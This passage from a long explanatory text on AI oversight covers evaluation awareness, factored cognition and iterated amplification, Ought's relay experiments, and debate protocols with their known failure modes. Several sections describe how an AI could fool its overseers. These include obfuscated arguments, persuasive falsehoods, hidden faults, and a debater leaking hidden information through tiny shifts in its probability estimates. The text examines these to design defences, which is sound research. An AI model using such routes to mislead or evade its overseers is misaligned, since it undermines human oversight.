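They also need a way to check whether this has worked. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it is being tested can give the test away. The model's answer may also be misleading. In some of the experiments by Nayan and colleagues, rewording the prompts made the models' own judgements less accurate than chance, but probes of the network's internal activity could still tell tests from real use almost perfectly.

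## Factorisation: splitting a task into parts small enough to check

The overseers in these tests had to judge long pieces of somebody else's work. Factorisation would give each overseer only a small piece, which they could judge with little background.

Suppose a supplier asks the company to open port 5432 in the firewall. The engineer deciding whether to do it sends out three sub-questions. Does the address in the request belong to the supplier? Which program answers on that port? What could someone who reached that program read or change? The last question can't be answered in a few minutes, so the worker who receives it asks for a list of the tables the program can open, then sends each table to someone else with the question "Does this contain customers' names?"

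Each worker combines the answers to their own sub-questions and passes a short answer up. The engineer learns that opening the port would expose customers' names but never sees the table, and the worker who looks at the table never hears about the supplier. The workers can be people or copies of a model.

### HCH and iterated amplification

Christiano's idealised version is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a perfect model of that same person, which can consult further copies, and so on without end. Write H(q; M) for the answer that person H gives to question q when H can put sub-questions to a machine M. HCH is then a machine that satisfies

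HCH(q) = H(q; HCH) for every question q.

Nobody can build an infinite tree, but iterated amplification approaches one in rounds:

1. Train a model A₀ to imitate H working alone for a short time.
2. Let H answer questions with the help of many copies of A₀. This is the amplification step.
3. Train a new model, A₁, to give the same answers without help. Researchers call this distillation.
4. Repeat with A₁ in place of A₀, so that each new model satisfies Aₙ₊₁(q) ≈ H(q; Aₙ).

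A₁ imitates a person with helpers, and A₂ imitates a person whose helpers have helpers. If H always asks three sub-questions, A₅ imitates a tree of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 workers, although it answers by itself. Each round adds a level to the tree, so A₁₀₀ would imitate more than 10³⁰ workers even if each worker asked only two sub-questions.

The starting unit is small because developers can collect thousands of examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very few of what a person does in ten years.

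DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo improved in a similar way. Searching possible continuations found better moves than its neural network could pick at a glance, and training the network to pick those moves immediately made the next search better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that iterated amplification has no equivalent of the rules of Go, which determine who won and so keep correcting the training however often it repeats. It relies instead on whatever opinion H and the copies of H arrive at about which advice is good.

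### Why this was meant to be safe

Iterated amplification trains a model to do what a person would do with slightly better help. A developer who wanted only capability could instead reward the model for results and accept the risk that its work only looks good.

A commenter on *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) quotes Ajeya Cotra's summary of the inductive argument for safety. The first assistant, A₀, is safe because it acts as a human assistant would. A person working with a team of such assistants should also be safe. A₁ is trained to copy that team, so it is safe if the training introduces no new behaviour. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

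That last condition may fail because an imitator can develop goals of its own, which Christiano relies on informed oversight to detect. One commenter also doubted the starting point. They thought most people, given enormous power over the universe, would probably destroy themselves by accident, so a faithful copy of a person might not be safe once developers had scaled it up.

Another commenter replied that the workers need only be "honest", in the narrow sense that they put all their effort into the question in front of them and send messages in plain English. An operator could then read the messages to find out what the whole organisation was doing. But training doesn't produce this kind of honesty by default. Workers rewarded for pleasing the level above may learn to send whatever answers win approval.

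### How errors add up

Suppose every answer in a tree has to be right, and each of the N workers makes an independent mistake with probability p. The whole tree is right with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ.

With three sub-questions per worker, the results are as follows.

| Levels below the root | Workers | Right if p = 1% | Right if p = 0.01% | Right if p is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 67% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
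| 5 | 364 | 2.6% | 96% | 99.96% |
| 10 | 88,573 | almost never | 0.014% | 92% |

A five-level tree of workers who are each right 99% of the time nearly always fails. For the whole tree to be right 99% of the time, each worker can make only about one mistake in 36,000 answers.

Redundancy can fix much of this. The company could give every question to three workers and accept the majority answer. If each worker is wrong with probability p = 1%, two or more are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.03%. The five-level tree is then right 90% of the time instead of 2.6%, and it needs 1,092 answers instead of 364. With five workers per question, it is right 99.6% of the time.

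The calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. The copies have the same weights, so they will often get the same questions wrong. Suppose 0.9% of answers are wrong because of random slips, and another 0.1% because every copy makes the same mistake. Voting can remove the slips, but each question still has a 0.1% chance of a shared mistake, so the tree is right at most 0.999³⁶⁴ = 69% of the time, however many copies vote. Using different models, or rewording the question, helps only if it changes which questions they get wrong.

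Requiring every answer to be right is too strict for some tasks. The engineer will refuse to open the port if any database table contains customers' names, so a worker who misses one such table does no harm if another worker finds a different one. Workers may also notice when two answers contradict each other. The table above is most relevant to tasks like a long calculation or a proof, where one wrong step spoils everything after it.

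### Ten minutes each

Ought tested factorisation on people before language models were good enough to use instead. From September to November 2018, players in a relay each had ten minutes on a programming problem before passing their notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the problems as similar to those on Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. A typical problem is to find the smallest cube number whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes.

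Goldhaber and Evans report that the teams solved some problems but were less efficient than one person working alone. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. The player made the most progress when the notes ended with a clear next step that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Critics give a harsher account, in which players made little cumulative progress until someone ignored the notes and solved the problem in a single turn. Some supporters had also expected poor results. Before anyone had played, one guessed that the relay would take at least 50 times as long as one person working alone on the cube puzzle. If that person needed five hours, the relay would need at least 250 hours, or 1,500 turns.

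Goldhaber later wrote that the experiment is weak evidence about factorisation in general, since the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could have caused the trouble. The relay also arranged workers in a line rather than a tree, so players had to understand what strangers had done before them. A worker in HCH instead gets answers to questions they chose to ask.

Ought also built software that limited how many characters could enter or leave each workspace. It let some participants, called oracles, see all the background information and answer the easy sub-questions directly, so the others could work on steps where splitting the task might fail.

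### Checking an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) then tested whether people could check an argument split into parts, which should be easier than finding a solution. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid.

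The method accepted a claim only if the judges accepted every step. In a tree that produces an answer, any wrong step can ruin the result. With this method, wrongly rejecting a good step can at worst make it reject a true claim, and a false claim gets through only if the judges miss every flaw in the argument.

Ought had enough judgments to analyse 49 claims, of which 24 were true. Without arguments, the judges did no better than chance. When they judged arguments with both sub-claims and quotations, the method at its best settings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. So 91% of the accepted claims were true, but the method missed more than half of the true ones. These arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so if judges had accepted each step of a true argument independently, an acceptance rate of 81% per step would have been enough to produce a loss of this size.

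The result is weaker than it looks, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the judgments. The best settings relied on nearly the lowest estimate that any judge gave for a step. Under a more ordinary rule, which required the 25th percentile of the estimates to exceed 50%, only 60% of accepted claims were true, and the method classified 59% of all claims correctly.

Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, which adding more judges could help with. But they also shared a bias, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. Averaging more estimates wouldn't remove this bias, just as voting among copies of a model doesn't remove errors they all make.

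Some mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations described "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which on their own sound like teenagers. The full review makes it fairly clear that they are adults (one has finished college), but this evidence is too scattered to fit into a short quotation. Under the more ordinary rule, nine false claims got through, and in eight of those cases judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. Such gaps are hard to notice for a worker who sees only one piece.

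Ought hoped that deeper trees would eventually let people check claims about whole collections of books. The experiment doesn't show whether that would work. Accuracy was slightly higher for arguments with sub-claims than for those with quotations alone (69% against 65% at the best settings), but Ought couldn't tell whether the difference was real.

### From GPT-3's arithmetic to a million moves

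EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, ran an early test in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had to evaluate nested expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. In one condition, GPT-3 had to answer immediately, and in the other it saw ten worked examples and wrote out the intermediate steps. For harder problems, built from functions that depend on other functions, EleutherAI used separate queries to list the values needed and then combine them.

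| Task | Depth | Correct with steps | Correct directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested expressions | 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% |
| Nested expressions | 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% |
| Nested expressions | 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Branching functions | 1 | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| Branching functions | 2 | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| Branching functions | 3 | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Splitting helped at every depth, and not just because GPT-3 produced more text. GPT-3 did slightly worse when EleutherAI added blank spaces before the direct answer to match the computation the model used to write the steps. Accuracy still fell quickly as the problems got deeper, and even faster when they branched.

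GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22% on word problems with five possible answers, close to the 20% expected from guessing, whether or not the examples included solutions. EleutherAI suspected that the steps in those solutions still required large conceptual leaps. Current models can do this arithmetic easily, but it still matters whether a task has a known procedure for splitting it into parts.

More recently, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) tested factorisation on a long task with a known procedure. Language models solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, with 20 discs, which takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Each call to a model chose one move, and the system repeated the call until one answer was far enough ahead in votes. It finished without a mistake. Without voting, even a model that made an average of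 one mistake per million moves would have had only about a 35% chance of doing so.

This is good evidence that redundancy can stop errors from accumulating over a long task when each step is tiny and most mistakes are random. It is much weaker evidence about problems that people don't yet know how to solve, because the researchers gave the model the rule for choosing each move.

### Can people split a problem they don't understand?

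Critics of factorisation usually argue from experience at work. One engineer recalls that members of ten-person teams constantly had to explain things to one another, because the best fix for a laser problem might be to change an algorithm or to find out that the customer needed something slightly different. Each person therefore had to understand much of the others' work. The engineer expects that the project would have collapsed if the company had replaced the ten people with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time.

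The underlying difficulty is that choosing good sub-questions is a large part of solving a problem, and people often discover what they should have asked only after answering something else. Suppose each answered question increases a person's understanding by a fixed percentage, because better understanding leads to better questions. A worker in a tree who gains 10% from each excellent answer, but has time for only 20 questions, multiplies their understanding by 1.1²⁰, or about 7. Someone thinking alone might gain only 0.1% from each question but get through 10,000 of them over the years, multiplying their understanding by about 22,000.

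Real progress comes in jumps, so the numbers are only illustrative. The worker could also ask a helper what to ask next, but the helper would need most of the same understanding to answer usefully.

The critics add that if a task needs every part, one part nobody can split is enough to block it. If people can split 99.9% of 10,000 sub-problems, ten remain. An organisation could give those ten to someone with more time or ability, but it would then need another way to check that person's work.

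Defenders point out that companies achieve things no individual could, partly by dividing the work. The critics accept this for assembly lines and many other kinds of production, but reply that a group of a hundred can always match one person by letting that person do the whole job. Factorisation requires the group to succeed when nobody does more than a small part of the job, and the existence of large companies doesn't show that this is possible.

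A better reply is that companies have problems that HCH would not. Economists usually attribute inefficiency within and between firms to people's differing interests. Employees try to take credit, hide mistakes and protect their departments. Copies of one person who all want to answer the question would have much less reason to behave this way. Also, once their designers had worked out a good way for the copies to cooperate, every copy could use it, whereas a company has to train each new employee.

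Even workers with shared interests need to pass on information. During the Covid pandemic, the members of one shared house trusted one another but still spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. They saved most of that time by putting a price on risk, so each person knew how much an outing would cost the others. A tree with unlimited free labour could spend many more hours negotiating than a household can. But extra workers don't help much if the information they need is scattered across the tree and nobody knows which pieces belong together.

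These replies make it reasonable to expect a team of copies to do better than a typical office of the same size. They don't show that the team can solve every problem it would need to, and the relay gives little reason for confidence about unfamiliar ones.

### Persuasive errors

Even if every worker means well, a large tree of workers may favour persuasive answers over true ones. Suppose a worker near the bottom ignores a question about a table and instead writes a gripping argument that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. If the worker above finds it convincing, they pass it up to the next level, where it is weighed against messages from other branches. Each level passes on what seems most important, so the messages that reach the top have been selected many times for seeming important.

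The danger grows with the size of the tree. If one answer in a million contains a compelling falsehood, a tree of 364 workers will almost never produce one, but a tree of 10³⁰ workers will produce about 10²⁴, and the people near the top will see only the most compelling of them. Redundancy may even do harm here, because an argument that fools one copy of a worker will probably fool the copies who vote on it.

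Restricting what workers can say would make persuasion harder. Someone who can answer only "yes" or "no" to "does this table contain customers' names?" may be wrong but can't argue for the answer, and Ought's character limits would have a similar effect. But harder questions need explanations, and short answers leave little room for them. Workers can also test some claims directly, for example by running a program instead of asking whether it works. The risk of persuasion is greatest for questions that nobody can test, including many about safety.

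### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky accepts for the sake of argument that each worker is safe, and asks why that would make the whole tree safe. He compares the tree to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole gives sensible answers in Chinese. Similarly, good people could carry out the steps of a dangerous program without knowing it. Their values affect only what they understand, so they can't object to a plan if none of them can see all of it.

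Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives (how quickly slopes change) without calculating all of them. The workers in his example start out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop work at the end of that day. He doesn't see how any number of them could invent the technique unless they were running a cleverer program without understanding it, in which case their good intentions would no longer protect anyone.

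In his comments in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano concedes that safe workers can carry out an unsafe search. But he thinks the danger comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever makes the workers approve, rather than from combining safe parts in itself. He wants to start with weak agents that do no such optimisation, combine them in ways that don't introduce any, and repeat. Whether that leaves enough capability depends on how much thinking people can split into parts, which he hoped to settle by experiment on simple tasks.

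The two also disagree about imitation. Yudkowsky finds exact imitation appealing because it would rule out hidden behaviour. People can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not whether it also uses the computer's memory chips to send radio signals. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would send no signals that the person wouldn't send. But perfect copying may require more ability than the original has, since it is harder to imitate a Go master's style well enough to fool a scholar than to beat the master. A merely convincing copy offers far less protection, because it could still do things that people can't detect.

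Christiano agrees that nobody can count on perfect imitation. He would rely on informed oversight and on the search for situations that trigger harm. If either turned out to be impossible, he wrote, he would be "largely convinced" that he was doomed. Factorisation therefore can't serve as an independent safeguard if informed oversight fails.

The amount of computation required is another problem. Yudkowsky understood an earlier version of the plan to involve training a million models to predict human behaviour and discarding any that predicted dishonestly. Christiano replied that a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable and that even a tenfold one was "almost totally doomed". He mentioned ways to avoid most of the slowdown, but had become pessimistic about the main one, representing the million models implicitly in a single system.

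### What is left when one model can work for hours

Christiano proposed iterated amplification when no model could do even a few minutes of general office work. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, now tracks their "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. METR's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, was about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

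A sixteen-hour task is equivalent to 96 ten-minute turns. If a model completes such a task half the time, and any mistake would ruin it, the model makes a mistake in about 0.7% of turns. In practice it probably makes more mistakes than that and corrects some of them, which is easier for a model that can look back at its own notes and code than for a relay player who has never seen them. The model still splits the task into steps, as GPT-3 did with its arithmetic, but it can now see the other steps while working on each one.

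Developers therefore no longer need a tree of ten-minute workers to get a day's work from AI. A company that insisted on one would probably get slower and worse results than a competitor that gave a single model the whole task. The performance argument for factorisation is now much weaker, at least for the kinds of task METR measures.

The safety argument for factorisation doesn't depend on how long a model can work. If a model fails at half of its 16-hour tasks, somebody has to find out which half, and this is harder if the model hides a fault on purpose. The company could let one model do the whole job and split only the checking, as Ought did with the film reviews. It would lose little of the model's performance, but it would give up the protection that comes from using workers who each know too little to plan an attack.

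This use of factorisation deserves more testing than it has had. The judges in Ought's experiment missed evidence that lay outside the piece they were shown. Similarly, a fault hidden in a day's worth of code may depend on several pieces that each look harmless. Someone would also have to check every piece, so a method such as debate, where the judge looks only at the part that two AIs dispute, might be more practical.

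## Debate: checking one branch of a long argument

Suppose the server AI has copied 1,048,576 customer records to a new machine and claims that every one arrived unchanged. A tree of workers would have to compare every record with its copy. In debate, a second AI looks for mistakes, and a human judge compares only one record.

Alice is the AI that makes the claim, and Bob is its opponent. Alice splits the claim in two, saying that the first half of the records arrived unchanged and that the second half did too. Bob picks the half he thinks contains a mistake. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until one record is left, which takes 20 rounds because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The judge compares the two copies of this record. Bob wins if they differ, and otherwise Alice wins.

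The whole argument is a tree with about a million end points, and the judge follows one path of 20 steps. One path is enough if Bob knows where the damaged record is, because he can lead the judge to it whatever Alice does. If no record is damaged, every path ends at an undamaged record and Alice wins. So Alice does best by telling the truth.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AIs on such games, played as debates in ordinary language. In one of their examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A debater who switches to a new argument loses, and refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win. These rules keep the debate on a single line of argument. After training, users can take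 the AI's answer without running a debate.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as closely related to factored cognition. But workers in HCH have to find good sub-questions before they know the answer, whereas Alice already has an answer and only has to choose steps that support it. Few students would think of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, but many can follow it. Much of the objection that people can't split a problem they don't understand therefore doesn't apply to debate. Bob can also point out evidence that Alice left out by attacking the claim that her steps together establish her conclusion.

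### What the 2018 theorem promises

Irving and his co-authors base their hopes for debate on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". To study what debate could achieve in theory, they replace the human judge with a fast computer program, H.

Without any help, H can answer only questions that it can solve itself. If an AI can show it one piece of evidence, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A debate adds replies, replies to those replies, and so on. Alice can win a debate about question q if

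there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … with H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1,

where Alice chooses x₁, x₃ and so on, and Bob chooses the rest. The theorem states that if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, a suitable H can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

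One example is counting the primes below an enormous number. Alice states how many there are in the whole range and in its lower half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. They keep halving the range until one number is left, and H tests whether that number is prime.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may require unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies H without mistakes. Debate also needs evidence that the debaters can't fake. For instance, a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody shows the judge the coin.

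Human judges don't meet these conditions. Irving and colleagues worry that people accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If Bob's correct argument relies on a fact that both AIs know but the judge doesn't believe, Alice can win with a lie. The judge may also not understand the final step. A dispute about a proof of several thousand pages might come down to one inference about "forgetful functors", a term the judge has never heard. The paper suggests using several judges, training them, and finding out which kinds of question they judge reliably.

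### When nobody can find the false step

Debate can fail even with a perfect judge if Bob can't find the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number x is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She splits the numbers that could be its smaller factor into two ranges and claims that neither range contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, because a fast test shows that x isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them, so he can't tell which claim is false. Alice doesn't know either, so questioning her won't help.

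Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. If each claim has q sub-claims, the tree has d levels and only one end point is false, Bob reaches it by guessing with probability

1/qᵈ.

With two sub-claims and 20 levels, the chance is one in 1,048,576. Bob is right but loses almost every debate, and in training Alice would lose only about one debate in a million because of her lie. If a judge spent ten minutes on each debate, catching the lie once would take about 20 years of nonstop judging.

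The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. In this example, Bob could show the judge the fast test instead. The problem is harder to avoid when his confidence comes from patterns in his training data that he can't turn into a short argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in practice, when OpenAI ran debates between people in 2020, mostly on simple but counterintuitive physics questions.

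### Writing out the whole argument

One repair is to make Alice write down every step before Bob replies. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) has Bob point to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can go through Alice's steps one by one instead of guessing what lies at the bottom of a tree, and a person could judge each step.

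For a computation with T steps, the debaters provably need only slightly more work than carrying it out, roughly T log T. When human answers are consistent, the number of human judgements does not depend on T. An honest debater can win with this amount of work even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

The theorem applies only to arguments that a person could in principle check from start to finish. Alice could write out a million comparisons of customer records but not every possible factor of a 600-digit number, so the protocol blocks her lie about primes. It also blocks true claims whose full justification is too long to write. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer every plausible objection in advance.

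Human judgements also vary. In the paper's example, an AI reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice might estimate that 75% of people would call a study flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. A small K means that no single uncertain judgement affects the result much, but K can be as large as T when the result is sensitive to every step.

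The number of human judgements doesn't depend directly on T, but it grows with K². The protocol as written needs 192 × (150K)² × log 100 samples to settle a dispute, which is about 20 million human answers even when K = 1. The constants in the proof are probably much larger than necessary.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the mistake

In the 2025 protocol, called prover–estimator debate, Alice can again leave most of the argument unwritten. Bob only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true, rather than find the false step.

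1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with the sub-claim that Alice picked. After d levels, a person judges the one that is left.

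Alice earns a reward when Bob's probability for a claim doesn't fit his probabilities for its sub-claims, but only if she predicted the direction of his error. At the end, the person's judgement replaces Bob's probabilities in this comparison.

In the example of the false prime, Bob starts by saying that x is not prime. He then gives each of the two ranges a 50% chance of containing the smaller factor. Whichever range Alice picks, he gives each half of it 25%, and after 20 levels his estimate is about one in a million. His estimates are consistent at every level, so Alice has no inconsistency to exploit. The last range almost certainly contains no factor, so Bob's estimate is off by only one in a million, and Alice could do better only if she knew where the factor is.

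Bob could now defeat an honest argument for a true claim by being slightly too pessimistic about many of its sub-claims, so the theorem requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

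Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about Alice's expected reward:

- An honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim and has a ρ-stable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- For any Alice, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error η.

Alice therefore earns less if she lies often. The limit on a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument can't help her deceive the judge. But if the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, an honest Alice may lose.

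Stability also determines how much the protocol helps. Training needs roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, compared with qᵈ when Bob has to guess. If a claim holds only when both of its sub-claims do, ρ is 2, because an error in either one overturns it. With 20 levels, ρᵈ and qᵈ are then both about a million, so the protocol is no improvement over guessing.

The result is much better when the evidence overlaps. If each claim rests on three true sub-claims and would survive the loss of any one, ρ is 1.5. A tree with 12 levels has 531,441 end points, but 1.5¹² is only about 130. The paper gives the example of a drug supported by a majority of studies, where a few bad studies don't change the conclusion. For mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof, the paper suggests having the AIs write proofs in Lean and using debate for the less precise claims.

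Under the theorem, Bob's effort counts as comparable to Alice's even if it is far larger. In the example with 12 levels, if η is a tenth of the honest reward, the bound on Bob's circuit is more than 800 billion steps for each bit of the question, leaving out an unspecified constant. Each step may consult Alice's model. Bob may need far less in practice, but the proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers. It doesn't show how to find him without them, so developers would have to hope that training finds something similar.

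The guarantee also applies only to the average over many questions, so Alice could answer nearly all of them correctly and still lie about the one command that matters. Random reviews have the same weakness.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by a debate's query complexity, defined as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to decide the debate correctly.

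Suppose a circuit of s simple logic gates can work out the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the location of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the location, the output of that gate and its two inputs, which takes

log₂(s) + 3 bits.

For a million gates, that is 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to show that if a debate of reasonable length can settle a problem, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits.

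The paper concludes that a judge needs only around 20 queries for a million-bit question, whatever the problem. That number is close to the minimum, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it for every problem. If checking the original debate takes a circuit of n² gates, the same construction needs 43 queries, though 43 bits is still very little to read.

However, a judge who can read a bit quickly may need much longer to understand what it refers to. For example, Bob can identify a clause in a contract with a short number, but a lawyer may need a day to decide what the clause means. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It is an open question whether the judge's work stays this small when the debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models behave this way.

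Other researchers want to remove Bob from the protocol. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single AI proves its answer to a judge, including for computations that rely on human judgements.

### The right verdict from selected evidence

All these protocols are designed to produce a correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can give the judge the right verdict and still use the debate for its own purposes.

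Suppose Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true. She has plenty of evidence to choose from, so if she also wants the judge to blame the maintenance crew, she can present true facts that suggest neglect. Bob has nothing false to object to, and the judge correctly finds the bridge unsafe. In the server room, an AI could similarly make a correct argument against opening a port while choosing facts that make the engineers distrust a rival system.

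Holland and her or his co-authors' mathematical model uses the 2023 protocol for uncertain judgements.

 In that protocol, Alice reports a probability at each step, and Bob can't successfully object to a very small error. Alice can therefore shift every estimate slightly up if a hidden statement is true and slightly down if it is false. Holland and colleagues prove that small enough shifts barely affect her chance of winning, while the information they reveal about the hidden statement grows with

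Δ² × T,

where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps, until the transcript has given the statement away.

This channel is slow. With K = 1, the theorem covers shifts of less than 1/2,400, such as reporting 60.04% instead of 60%. Revealing one yes-or-no fact at that rate would take on the order of millions of steps. Debaters who use ordinary language have much more freedom because they can choose whole facts as well as decimals. But the paper reports no experiment with people, and it measures the information in the transcript, not whether a judge's beliefs changed.

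As a partial remedy, Bob could also object when Alice's estimates lean the same way over many steps. A check over 256 steps would catch a steady shift of 1/2,400. An honest Alice would still win at least 60% of the time when her claim is true, while an Alice who kept shifting her estimates would win less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work to check the longer stretch. Alice might still avoid detection by shifting some estimates up and others down in a fixed pattern, because the check measures only the average. The paper claims protection only against the strategy it studies.

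### Experiments with judges

The 2018 paper included a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two AIs saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The table compares the judge's accuracy on random pixels with the share of debates that the honest AI won.

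| Pixels revealed | Judge without debate | Debate, liar must name a digit first | Debate, liar may change its story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Debate helped most when the liar had to commit to one answer. The comparison isn't exact, because the judge without debate chose among ten digits and the judge in these debates chose between two, but the experiment counted a win for the liar if any of the nine wrong digits would have fooled the judge. The task suited debate unusually well, since neither AI could lie about a pixel.

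Debates about a text work similarly when debaters can quote from a document that the judge hasn't read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used this kind of debate. Judges could ask questions and gave probabilities instead of a simple verdict, so a confused judge could express low confidence. The paper argues that debate is still useful if it leaves some questions unsettled, as long as judges aren't confidently wrong.

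More recent experiments have mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. In these experiments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues see "some positive signs" that debate makes judgements on standard datasets more accurate. But Engels and colleagues estimated that a judge far weaker than the debaters would do barely better than guessing.

Debate can also make a good judgement worse. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), language models had to identify how the parts of a written argument relate. One model made a first prediction, two others debated it, and a judge decided. Debating every case corrected 249 predictions but made 236 correct ones wrong.

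Debate clearly helped when the first model was uncertain. When the first model was confident, debate changed 49 predictions, 62% of them for the worse, because a debater could invent a plausible objection to a correct answer. The researchers therefore limited debate to the 14% of cases in which the first model was least certain.

That rule makes sense for labelling text but is risky for oversight. If the server AI has disabled an alarm, an overseer who sees no warnings may be very confident that all is well, so a rule that skips debate when the overseer is confident would skip it here.

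## What the restrictions cost, and whether combining them helps

The company could avoid that risk by debating every decision, but each debate takes time and computing power. If its restricted AI is slower, more expensive or less able than a competitor's unrestricted one, customers may leave, and the company will have a reason to loosen the restrictions. This competitiveness argument applies even to a method that works perfectly, because a restriction prevents no harm if developers don't use it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example. AI systems no better than those of 2010 couldn't cause a catastrophe, but a plan to build only such systems would fail because too many developers would gain by ignoring it.

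The argument is weaker where a failure would hurt the company itself. If the server AI wiped the database, the company would lose customers, so it will probably pay for a gate that prevents this. It has less reason to pay to prevent harm to other people, who would suffer nearly all the harm in a catastrophe.

### One-off costs, costs per action and lost abilities

The company pays some costs only once, such as the cost of writing a specification for its gate. If the specification and proof cost $200,000, that is $2 per command over 100,000 commands, or 2 cents over 10 million. One-off costs therefore matter least for a system that many people use and engineers rarely change. Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, but AI-written proofs should make such work much cheaper.

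Other costs recur with every action, because a person or a machine has to check each one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the company's expanded monitoring at about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. The share varies a lot between types of work and leaves out the people who answer the alerts. It is far more than the 1% that Christiano said would seem great to him, but far less than the tenfold slowdown that he thought would doom a method.

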